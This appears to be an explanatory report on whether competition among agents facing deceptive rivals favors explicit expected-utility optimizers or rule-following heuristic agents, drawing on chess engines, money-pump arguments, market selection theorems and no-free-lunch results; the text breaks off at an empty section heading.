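# Does Competition Favor Explicit Optimizers or Heuristic Agents When Opponents Deceive?

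## Calculating agents, rule-following agents and false information

In economics, game theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a shopper, a firm, or a program that plays poker or trades shares. Some agents estimate the likely result of each available action and choose the best one. Others follow a rule they have learned or been given. The two kinds compete in markets and games, and increasingly as AI systems acting for different owners. In all of these settings, a rival can profit by supplying false information.

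It is unclear whether competition with deceptive rivals favors calculating agents or rule-following ones. A calculating agent may work out that a rival is lying and exploit the lie. But its actions depend on the numbers in its calculation, so a rival who controls those numbers can steer it. The rival can't use them to steer an agent whose rule doesn't depend on them.

### How an agent decides

An *explicit optimizer* is an agent that, at the moment of choice, estimates the outcomes of several actions and takes the one with the highest expected value. The usual measure is expected utility. For an action A with possible outcomes o,

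EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, U(o) is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. A machine example is a chess program that examines thousands of continuations and plays the move that comes out best.

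A *heuristic agent* maps situations to actions by a fixed or learned rule, without comparing predicted outcomes at the moment of choice. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how a player catches a ball that is already high in the air. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings the player to where the ball lands, without any need to predict the landing point. A trading program that buys whenever offers to buy outnumber offers to sell is also a heuristic agent.

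The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a player catching a ball behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations", but Gigerenzer and Brighton answer that there is no evidence that brains do anything of the kind. An *as-if maximizer* is an agent whose behavior fits expected-utility maximization, whatever it computes inside. The claim that competition produces maximizers may be only about behavior, in which case the ball-catcher would count as a maximizer.

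### Chess programs between the two

Many real agents mix calculation and rules. Chess programs modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero use a neural network that outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game from a given position. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, explains how a search combines them. The program follows a line of moves from the current position, favoring moves that the policy rates highly or that scored well in earlier lines, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to revise its scores for the moves along the line, then starts again. A capture that wins a pawn may rank first initially, then drop once the search finds a dangerous reply.

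When the same network plays straight from its policy, without search, it is a heuristic agent. Braun rates it at 1,658 in this mode on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger side scores about ten times as many game points as its opponent. The rating rises to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, and 3,251 with 100,000.

An agent that values the position after each legal move and picks the best is halfway between one that plays from a policy alone and one that runs a tree search. It already counts as an explicit optimizer, though it looks only one move ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered a network from the open-source program Leela Chess Zero in a tournament in all three forms. It reached a rating of 2,292 with the policy alone, 2,418 with the value output alone and no tree search,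 and 2,858 with a search of 400 simulated lines per move.

An agent that follows a rule may have learned it from earlier optimization. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network on games that Leela had played against itself with search, to predict the moves the search favored. The finished network reaches a rating of 2,374 by playing its top-ranked move after a single pass, and 2,466 if it scores every legal move first. The single-pass version follows a rule, but that rule condenses the results of a great deal of searching. A program that searches can also learn from a network. The developers of Stockfish, the engine that regularly wins the computer championships, trained the evaluation network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a Leela network.

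In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, the AI researcher who posts as beren uses the term direct optimization for on-the-spot calculation and amortized optimization for the learned mapping, and adds that humans appear to do both. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behavior alone. For example, people have optimized the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap is not itself an optimizer because it runs no search.

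The ratings need careful reading because they vary with the opponents. One network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's judgments, and ran without a tree search, rated 2,895 against humans online but 2,299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks partly because of this gap. More important, chess results bear only on how an agent decides, since both players see the whole board and receive no reports about it. A player who misjudges a position can still fall into a trap, as Go programs of similar design have, but the ratings above do not measure how well either kind of agent copes with false inputs.

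### Which information an agent trusts

Suppose someone who wants the walker to get wet tampers with the forecast to show a 40% chance of rain when the true chance is still 60%. The walker now calculates that leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, against 5 for taking it, and so leaves it. The arithmetic is correct, but at the true chance of rain this choice is worth only 4, while a neighbor who carries an umbrella every day out of habit gets 5.

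The formula takes the probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as setting aside the more substantial questions about which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. So how an agent decides can vary independently of which information it trusts. A calculating agent might disregard the forecast and use thirty years of rainfall records. A rule-following agent might take the umbrella only when the forecast shows more than a 50% chance of rain. If the forecast is falsely low, this agent gets just as wet as a calculating agent who believes it.

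Common usage tends not to distinguish how simple a rule is from what information it ignores. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as processes that "ignore part of the information". If such a heuristic beats a calculating agent when opponents lie, it may have won because its rule is simple or because it ignored the input that contained the lies. To find out, an experimenter has to vary either the rule's simplicity or its inputs while holding the other fixed, but many studies change both.

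*Deception* means signals or moves that an opponent makes to give an agent false beliefs. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deception doesn't require a false statement. For example, a householder who wants to catch a thief might pack a bag as though leaving on holiday. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes an artificial buyer that acts to mislead a watching seller about its preferences, and so gets the item it wants at a lower price. Whether or not software has intentions, a program's signal counts as deception if the program, or the process that trained it, arrived at the signal because the false belief is advantageous.

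Noise is error that nobody directs at a target. A poor thermometer reads too high on some days and too low on others, and if the errors are independent, taking more readings will average them out, whereas a deceiver can put the error where it does the most damage and move it once the victim has adapted. Secrecy leaves someone without information, as when a person hides a page of the newspaper from a reader. Some philosophers count this as deception, but ignorance of a fact differs from a mistaken belief about it, and an agent that knows it lacks information can allow for the gap.

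### Matching pennies

A small game shows what it means for an opponent to adapt. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. Even wins Odd's penny if the coins match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ.

Suppose Even shows heads 70% of the time. Odd's *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's strategy, is to show tails every round. Odd then wins 70% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 pennies per round. If Even instead picks heads or tails with equal chance, Odd can't average more than 0. When both players use this equal mix, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. The value of the game, its average result at equilibrium, is 0. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more than this value a best-responding opponent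 gains against it. Showing heads 70% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4, and the equal mix has an exploitability of 0.

The even mix is safe, but it earns nothing on average against a bad player either. If Odd has shown heads in 70 of the last 100 rounds, Even could switch to heads every time and expect to win 0.4 pennies a round. To do this, Even needs an *opponent model*, an estimate of how the opponent plays based on what it has observed. Covering the coin only keeps a choice secret, but Odd can also deceive Even by distorting this model. Odd deliberately shows too many heads, accepts some losses while Even settles on heads, then switches to tails and wins a penny every round until Even notices.

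### A market with a liar

The same issues arise in a simple market. An asset is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a trader may buy it at a price of 0 before learning its value. Each round, the trader receives one report, good or bad. Honest reporters are right 80% of the time. A share q of the reports comes from a liar who knows the true value and always reports the opposite. The trader cannot tell who sent a report.

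A report is then right with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). Consider a trader who buys on good reports and stays out on bad ones. Good reports arrive in half of the rounds, so the trader's average earnings per round are

½ × [2 × 0.8 × (1 − q) − 1] = 0.3 − 0.8q

With no liar, the trader earns 0.3 a round. Earnings fall to zero at q = 0.375, when the liar still sends well under half of the reports, and at q = 0.6 the trader loses 0.18 a round. A rule of never buying always earns 0, so it does better than the trader only when q is above 0.375.

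Calculation alone does not protect a trusting trader from losses. An explicit optimizer that believes q is 0.2 calculates that a good report has a 64% chance of being right, for an expected gain of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so it buys. A rule-follower who buys on good news makes the same trades, so if q is really 0.6, both lose 0.18.

A calculator that knows both the liar's share and the liar's habit does much better. At q = 0.6 only 32% of reports are right, so after a *bad* report the asset has a 68% chance of being worth +1. The calculator inverts the reports, buying on bad ones, and gains 0.18 a round. A fixed rule of buying on bad reports would earn just as much, but the calculator can find the inversion without anyone building it in and can drop it when its estimates change.

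The liar has a reply, which is to lie less. If the liar lies 70% of the time and tells the truth otherwise, the share of correct reports becomes 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. The reports are now worthless, and no trader can average more than 0, however well it calculates. (Below q = 0.375 the liar cannot manage this. Even constant lying leaves more right reports than wrong ones, and the trusting trader stays in profit.) The liar might go further still and tell the truth every time, to punish a trader who has learned to invert. With q at 0.6, the average earnings per round are:

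| Trader's policy | Liar always lies | Liar lies 70% of the time | Liar always tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys on good reports | −0.18 | 0 | +0.42 |
| Buys on bad reports | +0.18 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Never buys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trader with a correct model of the liar knows which column applies and can choose the best entry in it. Never buying is always an option, so this trader never does worse on average than one who ignores the reports. A trader with a wrong model can do worse. One who keeps inverting the reports after the liar has turned truthful loses 0.42 a round, more than twice what the naive trader loses to a constant liar.

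A correct model may be hard to learn, because the trader has to infer the liar's habit from past reports, and honest reporters make mistakes too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies a related problem, in which people with private information about an asset distort their announcements to move its price. Since even honest private information is noisy, the public has trouble telling a lie from an error, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out. If the honest reporters in the example never erred, a single wrong report would expose a liar. But they are only 80% accurate, so someone who lies occasionally can pass for an honest reporter.

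## Theoretical arguments that competition selects for expected-utility maximizers

In a market with a liar, a calculating trader may do better or worse than a rule-follower, depending on how well it has modeled the liar. Two well-known arguments hold more generally that competition leaves only agents that behave like expected-utility maximizers. According to the exploitation argument, rivals can drain the resources of any agent with inconsistent preferences. According to the market selection argument, wealth flows to the agents that forecast best. The usual versions of both arguments leave out deception.

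### Money pumps

Suppose an agent would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. If the agent starts with an apple and a trader offers these swaps in order, it ends up with an apple again but three pennies poorer, and the trader can start over. Such a sequence of trades is called a *money pump*. The agent accepts every trade willingly, but by its own standards it would have done better to refuse them all.

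To get from here to expected utility, the argument needs a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit expected-utility maximization if and only if its preferences among lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
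- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent that keeps swapping apples in a circle violates transitivity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. If a money pump existed for every axiom, and competent AI systems avoided money pumps, then they would act as if they maximized expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends this claim. It argues that if a machine intelligence still goes in circles somewhere, humans will be unable to see it, so they may as well treat the machine as having a coherent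 preference ordering.

A policy is dominated if another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated policies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about losses or exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments establish sure losses only for agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability or who update them wrongly, and they place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

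Thornley then attacks the money pump for completeness. Imagine an agent that owns a Fabergé egg and could exchange it for its long-lost wedding album. It prefers neither. It isn't indifferent either, because adding a dollar to the egg would not settle the choice, as it would if the two were exactly tied. Completeness rules out gaps like this one. The pump has two steps:

1. The agent swaps the egg for the album, since it does not prefer the egg.
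2. It swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it does not prefer the album to that.

An agent that trades an egg for an album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, ends up worse off than if it had kept the egg. But its preferences didn't force the second trade. It could follow a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from them. So an agent can be safe from these pumps without being an expected-utility maximizer.

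In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that there is a theorem showing that if an agent has a price for every swap and no one can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than expected-utility maximization. Shah's theorem also assumes complete preferences, since the agent can price every swap. Shah concluded that they agreed on the facts and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a major error. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, formalizes the broader claim that an agent playing any game would do better as a Bayesian utility maximizer, and proves it false in general.

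### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, finds other faults in the argument. No one has produced a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This is odd, but it involves no guaranteed loss. Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump for it succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

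Bales's main objection is that competition may not remove exploitable agents. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Under majority vote the board's preferences are circular, which in principle exposes it to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off. Many companies' boards vote this way despite harsh competition, so presumably the danger is small or voting has benefits that outweigh it. To run a money pump, a rival has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. Making an AI's preferences fully consistent also takes effort that could have gone into improving other abilities, such as its understanding of finance, and exact expected-utility calculation over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable.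 Bales concludes that competition may push AI systems toward approximate expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations where exploitation is a real threat.

Consistent preferences do very little to protect an agent from liars. Bales observes that fraudsters succeed by supplying false information, and could do so even if their victims satisfied every axiom. Suppose an agent values a genuine Roman coin at $100 and a fake at $1. A forged certificate convinces it that a fake has a 90% chance of being genuine. The agent then values the coin at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = $90.10, so it pays $80 for a coin it would value at $1 if it knew it was fake. The seller can repeat this for as long as the agent believes the certificates. An agent that follows Thornley's policy is no safer, because a liar can misdescribe the goods or future trades. The exploitation argument is about how an agent decides, and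 doesn't cover which information it should trust.

A defender of the argument can drop the theorems and argue directly from training and competition. On this view, agents that care only about the resulting state of the world will be easier to train than agents that also care about how they act. For example, a trading firm sees its profit or loss every day, but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. An agent with no restrictions on its actions can also use every tactic available to a restricted rival, and more.

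These advantages are real but may be modest. A developer could train one agent purely for profit, then train another to copy it except where a trade would be illegal. Two training runs cost more than one, but the same order of magnitude. Chess programs consider only legal moves, yet are far stronger than humans. Customers may also prefer a restricted agent, since an unrestricted one can do more damage when it miscalculates. Restrictions can also protect against deception. An agent that cares only about outcomes will send money to a stranger if a message makes the payment look profitable enough, whereas one that refuses all payments to unverified accounts won't. The fraudster can still try to fake the verification.

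### Firms that act as if they maximize

Economists used a selection argument decades earlier to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. Critics had objected that managers lack the information and tools for the necessary calculations. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that markets select firms with positive profits, and that "it does not matter through what process of reasoning or motivation" firms achieve them (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953 that firms whose behavior is consistent with rational, informed maximization will prosper and expand while others lose resources, so economists may assume that the survivors maximize. In this report's terms, Friedman expected competition to produce as-if maximizers.

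Alchian's version requires much less of the survivors. He compared competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A firm that believes false reports can therefore last indefinitely if its competitors believe more of them. Selection also can't favor a maximizer if none has entered the market.

Even a true maximizer may go bankrupt. In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms with random profits that maximize the expected discounted value of their future dividends. Blume and Easley explain that such a firm pays out all reserves above a certain level, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Some other policies give firms a chance of surviving forever, so if new entrants vary enough, almost all of the old firms will eventually be non-maximizers.

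### When accurate forecasters take over

For investors, the selection argument has a proof. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions*, showed that markets drive out inaccurate forecasters under certain conditions, which Beker (2016), in *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, sets out:

- Every trader maximizes expected utility according to its own beliefs.
- Markets are dynamically complete, so traders can construct a bet on any event.
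- The total amount of goods stays within fixed limits.
- All traders have the same discount factor, the weight they give to consumption one period later relative to consumption now.
- At least one trader eventually makes accurate predictions.

Under these conditions, every trader who becomes accurate survives, and the wealth of every trader who never does shrinks to zero, regardless of their attitudes to risk. In 2006 Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the result to any outcome in which no trader can gain without another losing, as long as the total amount of goods stays within limits.

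Both results compare one maximizer with another. A trader who believes a liar and invests accordingly still maximizes expected utility, but loses because their beliefs are wrong. The theorems therefore mainly concern which information an agent trusts. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that almost any series of forecasts is consistent with rational choice theory, because for any rule that turns past events into forecasts, some prior would produce the same forecasts by Bayesian updating.

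### A deceived bettor against a fixed rule

A small betting market shows how much a false belief can cost. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley describe traders who repeatedly bet on whether event A or event B will happen. One security pays 1 if A happens, and another pays 1 if B happens. The traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Such a trader always divides its investment between the two securities in proportion to its beliefs. If trader i gives A a probability of ρᵢ and trader j gives it ρⱼ, and both reinvest the same share of their wealth, then the ratio of i's wealth to j's changes each round by a factor of

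ρᵢ / ρⱼ if A happens, or (1 − ρᵢ) / (1 − ρⱼ) if B happens.

Let the true chance of A be 0.6. A calculating trader knows this, while a rule-follower always divides its money equally. Each starts with $100, and for simplicity neither spends anything. Together they put $110 on A and $90 on B, so the security for A costs 0.55 and the one for B costs 0.45. If A happens, the calculating trader ends with 60 / 0.55 = $109 and the rule-follower with 50 / 0.55 = $91. If B happens, they end with $89 and $111. The calculating trader's wealth relative to its rival's has grown by a factor of 1.2 or shrunk by a factor of 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of this ratio is

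0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per round.

This adds up. If A happens in 60 of 100 rounds, the calculating trader ends up with 7.5 times as much as the rule-follower.

Now suppose a liar convinces the calculating trader that A has a chance of 0.8. It stakes 80% of its money on A, and its relative wealth changes by a factor of 1.6 or 0.4:

0.6 × ln 1.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.085 per round.

The trader now loses about four times as fast as it gained before. After the same 100 rounds, the rule-follower has about 4,700 times as much money as the trader. Dividing money equally is also an error, but a smaller one than the liar has produced. The trader would still stay ahead after a milder lie that left its belief between 0.5 and about 0.695.

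The example assumes that the trader keeps believing the liar. A trader that checks its forecasts would expect A in about 80 of 100 rounds and see it in 60, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. But it may notice too late, because after 25 rounds with 15 A's, the evidence against a probability of 0.8 is suggestive but not overwhelming, and the trader already has only an eighth of its rival's wealth.

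In the Blume and Easley survey, when two Bayesian traders can both learn the truth, the one with fewer parameters to estimate eventually takes the wealth. For each extra parameter, the wealth ratio moves against the more elaborate learner roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds multiplies the disadvantage by about ten. A trader that also estimates how often reporters lie therefore has a disadvantage with no offsetting benefit if nobody is lying. But if someone is lying, a trader whose simpler model doesn't allow for liars may never learn the truth, and then it loses much faster, at a steady rate per round like the one above.

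In these models no trader can change what another believes. The economist Norman notes that the theorems take the true path of the economy as given. They also assume that some trader comes to predict accurately, which a liar tries to prevent. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, come closer to modeling deception by letting traders gather different information, and find that how traders gather it affects their survival. Blume and Easley report that in this line of work better-informed traders drive out worse-informed ones under some conditions, but that the amount of noise in the market also matters. As of 2008 they thought economists could say little about selection among traders with unequal information.

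### Markets in which mistaken traders survive

Mistaken traders can also do well when no one else is more mistaken. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) modeled traders who misjudge how much returns vary. These traders take on too much risk, so they can earn higher average returns. De Long and colleagues concluded that such traders will, with probability close to one, eventually own a large share of total wealth.

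Blume and Easley dispute this with a coin-betting example in which a correct bet doubles the stake. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a trader who divides its money 60/40 multiplies it by 1.04 on average each round. An overconfident trader who divides it 80/20 averages 1.12, but a few lucky winners raise that average. Long-run survival depends on average logarithmic growth, which is -0.085 a round for the overconfident trader and 0.020 for the accurate one. With any fixed number of traders, even the lucky ones eventually lose. De Long and colleagues get the opposite result because they assume, in effect, an unlimited number of traders, so some are always lucky enough to raise the group's total. Their model also takes prices as given, whereas mistaken traders in a real market would push prices against themselves. Still, if a very large number of deceived agents compete for only a short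 time, their combined share may well grow.

A patient trader can outgrow a more accurate one. With logarithmic utility, a trader reinvests a share of its wealth equal to its discount factor. If the rule-follower that divides its bets equally reinvests 97% and the accurate trader reinvests 95%, the rule-follower's share of their combined wealth slowly approaches 100%. Its advantage from saving is ln(0.97 / 0.95) ≈ 0.021 a round, slightly more than the 0.020 it loses by betting badly.

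Economic growth can have a similar effect. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), by Kogan, Ross and colleagues, is one of several papers in which the market fails to select the best forecasters. Blume and Easley attribute these failures to a total supply of goods that can grow without limit. They give traders utility of the form c^δ / δ, where c is consumption, a higher δ means less aversion to risk, and δ = 0 corresponds to logarithmic utility. In an economy that grows at a rate g, each trader gets a survival bonus of δ × g. A trader with δ = 0.5 who wrongly puts the chance of A at 0.5 therefore outlasts an accurate trader with logarithmic utility once growth exceeds about 4% a period. If both have the same δ, the bonus cancels out. In a later paper, Kogan and colleagues showed that the market does select the best forecasters if either the total supply of goods or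 relative risk aversion has an upper limit, and that the result doesn't extend much further.

Mistaken traders can also prosper when markets are missing. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders buy an asset that will double their money. One wrongly expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate trader has no security with which to bet against this optimism, and its share of their joint wealth falls from a half to about 2.5% by the tenth period. A lie that makes an agent too optimistic can thus leave it richer than its rivals, although it spends less along the way than it would if it knew the truth.

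### Behavior and internal computation

Where their conditions hold, both arguments support predictions about how an agent behaves, but they don't establish what it computes. An agent is unlikely to keep paying for trades that return it to its original holdings if rivals can profit from them. In a complete market with equally patient traders, an agent needs accurate beliefs to keep its wealth.

Behavior that fits expected utility may not be distinctive, because some utility function will fit anything an agent does unless one restricts what the agent can care about. Bales points out that the apple-swapper fits if its utilities depend on time. It might value a banana now, a carrot a moment later and an apple after that.

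In the betting market, a trader's wealth depends only on how it divides its money. A trader that always puts 60% on A without estimating anything earns the same in every round as one that calculates the 60% from a probability and a utility function, so the market doesn't select for either. A heuristic agent can even beat an explicit optimizer with perfectly accurate beliefs. In the coin-betting example, a maximizer whose utility is the square root of consumption would stake about 69% on heads, which gives a logarithmic growth rate of only 0.001 a round. A fixed 60/40 rule grows at 0.020 if both reinvest the same share. The maximizer's bet is optimal for its utility function, but that function favors more risk than is best for long-run growth.

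Some successful rules also ignore information that a rival could manipulate. Blume and Easley describe work from 2005 by Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev and others on investors who ignore current prices when dividing their money among assets. An investor who divides its money in proportion to the assets' expected relative payoffs drives out the others, as long as none of the others ends up holding the whole market. A rival can't mislead this investor by distorting prices, but false reports about what the assets will pay could still mislead it, because the rule needs correct expected payoffs.

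## What the no-free-lunch theorems say about adversaries

Money pumps and market selection are arguments for maximizers. People sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorems* for the opposite view. These theorems show that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems, which seems to imply that elaborate calculation has no advantage over a simple rule.

### The theorem and its smallest case

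A search problem here is a function f that gives each point in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. The points might be settings on a machine, and the values its output at each setting. A search algorithm queries a point, learns its value, and uses everything it has seen to choose the next point, never querying the same one twice. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two such algorithms a and b, and any number of queries m,

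Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where d is a sequence of m values, P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a sees that sequence when the problem is f, and the sums run over every function from X to Y. If all functions are equally likely, any score that depends only on the values seen has the same average for both algorithms.

The smallest case has two points, A and B, each with a value of 0 or 1. There are four possible functions and only two deterministic algorithms, because only one point is left after the first query.

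| Function | Value at A | Value at B | Sequence if A comes first | Sequence if B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four sequences, once each, so any measure of performance has the same average in both. An algorithm that chooses its first point at random is a mixture of these two algorithms, so it has that average too.

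Larger cases work the same way, even if an algorithm's later queries depend on earlier values. If you know a deterministic algorithm and the full sequence of values it received, you can work out which points it queried, and therefore which function it was searching. So different functions produce different sequences. With three points there are eight functions and eight possible sequences, so each sequence occurs exactly once.

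One consequence is that, averaged over all functions, a program that climbs toward higher values finds the maximum no faster than one that heads downhill. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives a similar example about learning from track records. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's in most contests so far. Averaged over all possible worlds, predicting that Smith will keep winning does no better on new contests than predicting that Jones will win from now on. An agent that uses a source's record to decide whether to trust it therefore has to assume that the record carries over to new cases. This assumption is usually sensible, but a liar can exploit it by first building up a good record, as Odd did by showing heads before switching to tails.

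### Why real problems seldom meet the condition

The theorem can also hold for classes smaller than the set of all possible functions. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes the exact condition. If all functions in a class are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on it if and only if the class is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the points always gives a function in the class. For example, if each of four points has a value of 0 or 1, the four functions with a single 1 form a closed class. Adding just one function with two 1s makes the class no longer closed, because the other five ways of placing two 1s are missing.

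Closed classes are rare. On four points with two values, only 31 of the 65,535 possible classes are closed, and the share falls very fast as the number of points grows. Rarity alone doesn't show that the problems people care about fall outside closed classes, since those problems are not a random selection. But they usually have some notion of nearby points, and limits on how much values can differ between them. For example, the temperature may range from 5 to 25 degrees over a day but never jump by 20 degrees within an hour. Shuffling the hours would produce such jumps, so the class of realistic days isn't closed.

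If functions have unequal probabilities, the condition is that any two functions with the same values in a different order are equally likely. In the two-point case, this fails when f₂ and f₃ have different probabilities. An algorithm that starts at A finds a 1 on its first query if the function is f₃ or f₄, while one that starts at B does so if it is f₂ or f₄. Starting at A therefore raises the chance of finding a 1 on the first query by P(f₃) − P(f₂). Wolpert generalizes this into a formula in which an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it meets. He regards the uniform average as a tool for proving such results, and says the theorems do not advocate it as a description of the world.

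He also warns that knowing the real world is non-uniform doesn't help unless its structure is also known and built into the algorithm. In the two-point case, someone who knows only that f₂ and f₃ have different probabilities still can't tell where to start.

### A small free lunch for simple problems

Simplicity is a natural candidate for this structure. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Under this weighting, some algorithms beat others once the search space is large enough. For example, a very short program can produce a function that is 1 at the first point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at some arbitrary point instead, the program must also specify that point. The two functions contain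 the same values but have different probabilities, so the condition for no free lunch fails.

The advantage is limited, however, because some simple functions are hard to search. A "needle in a haystack" function is 0 everywhere except for a single 1. With a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify the needle's position, but finding it takes 500,000.5 queries on average if every position is equally likely. Everitt and colleagues proved that such functions have enough weight to make the expected search time grow in proportion to the number of points for any algorithm. The constant of proportionality may be tiny, perhaps around 2^(−100) for some programs, so algorithms may still differ greatly in practice. Wolpert replies to such work that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world.

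### Opponents who choose the problem

A random draw is a poor model of a rival, who can choose the problem. If a program searches 1,000 points in an order that its rival can predict, the rival can hide the needle at the last point, and the program will need all 1,000 queries. Everitt and colleagues show that every deterministic search algorithm has a worst function like this, which can be found by simulating the algorithm on every function. This holds whether the algorithm calculates its next query or follows a fixed list. Searching in random order cuts the expected number of queries to 500.5 wherever the rival hides the needle.

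In games, some algorithms can be better than others even when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible games. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), studied self-play in which players practice together to prepare a champion, who then meets an outside antagonist. Their smallest example gives the champion two strategies and the antagonist two replies to each, with every payoff either ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible games. Suppose the players can try only two of the four pairings, and find that strategy 1 earns ½ against one reply and strategy 2 earns 1 against one reply. Because the antagonist will choose the reply that gives the champion the lower payoff, strategy 1 is sure to earn only ½, while strategy 2 is equally likely to earn ½ or 1, for an average of ¾.

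A champion that uses whichever strategy did better in practice scores 0.69 on average over all 16 games, and one that uses whichever did worse scores 0.56. The average rises to 0.72 if the champion instead practices against both replies to strategy 1 and keeps that strategy only if both give a payoff of 1. The original theorem doesn't apply because the score depends on untried replies as well as the payoffs seen. In the practice results above, strategy 2 stays ahead by ¼ on average even if the antagonist knows only one of the four payoffs. Wolpert and Macready add that the original theorem still holds for typical biological coevolution, where there is no champion and no final match, provided that populations never return to an earlier state.

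### Searching for an equilibrium

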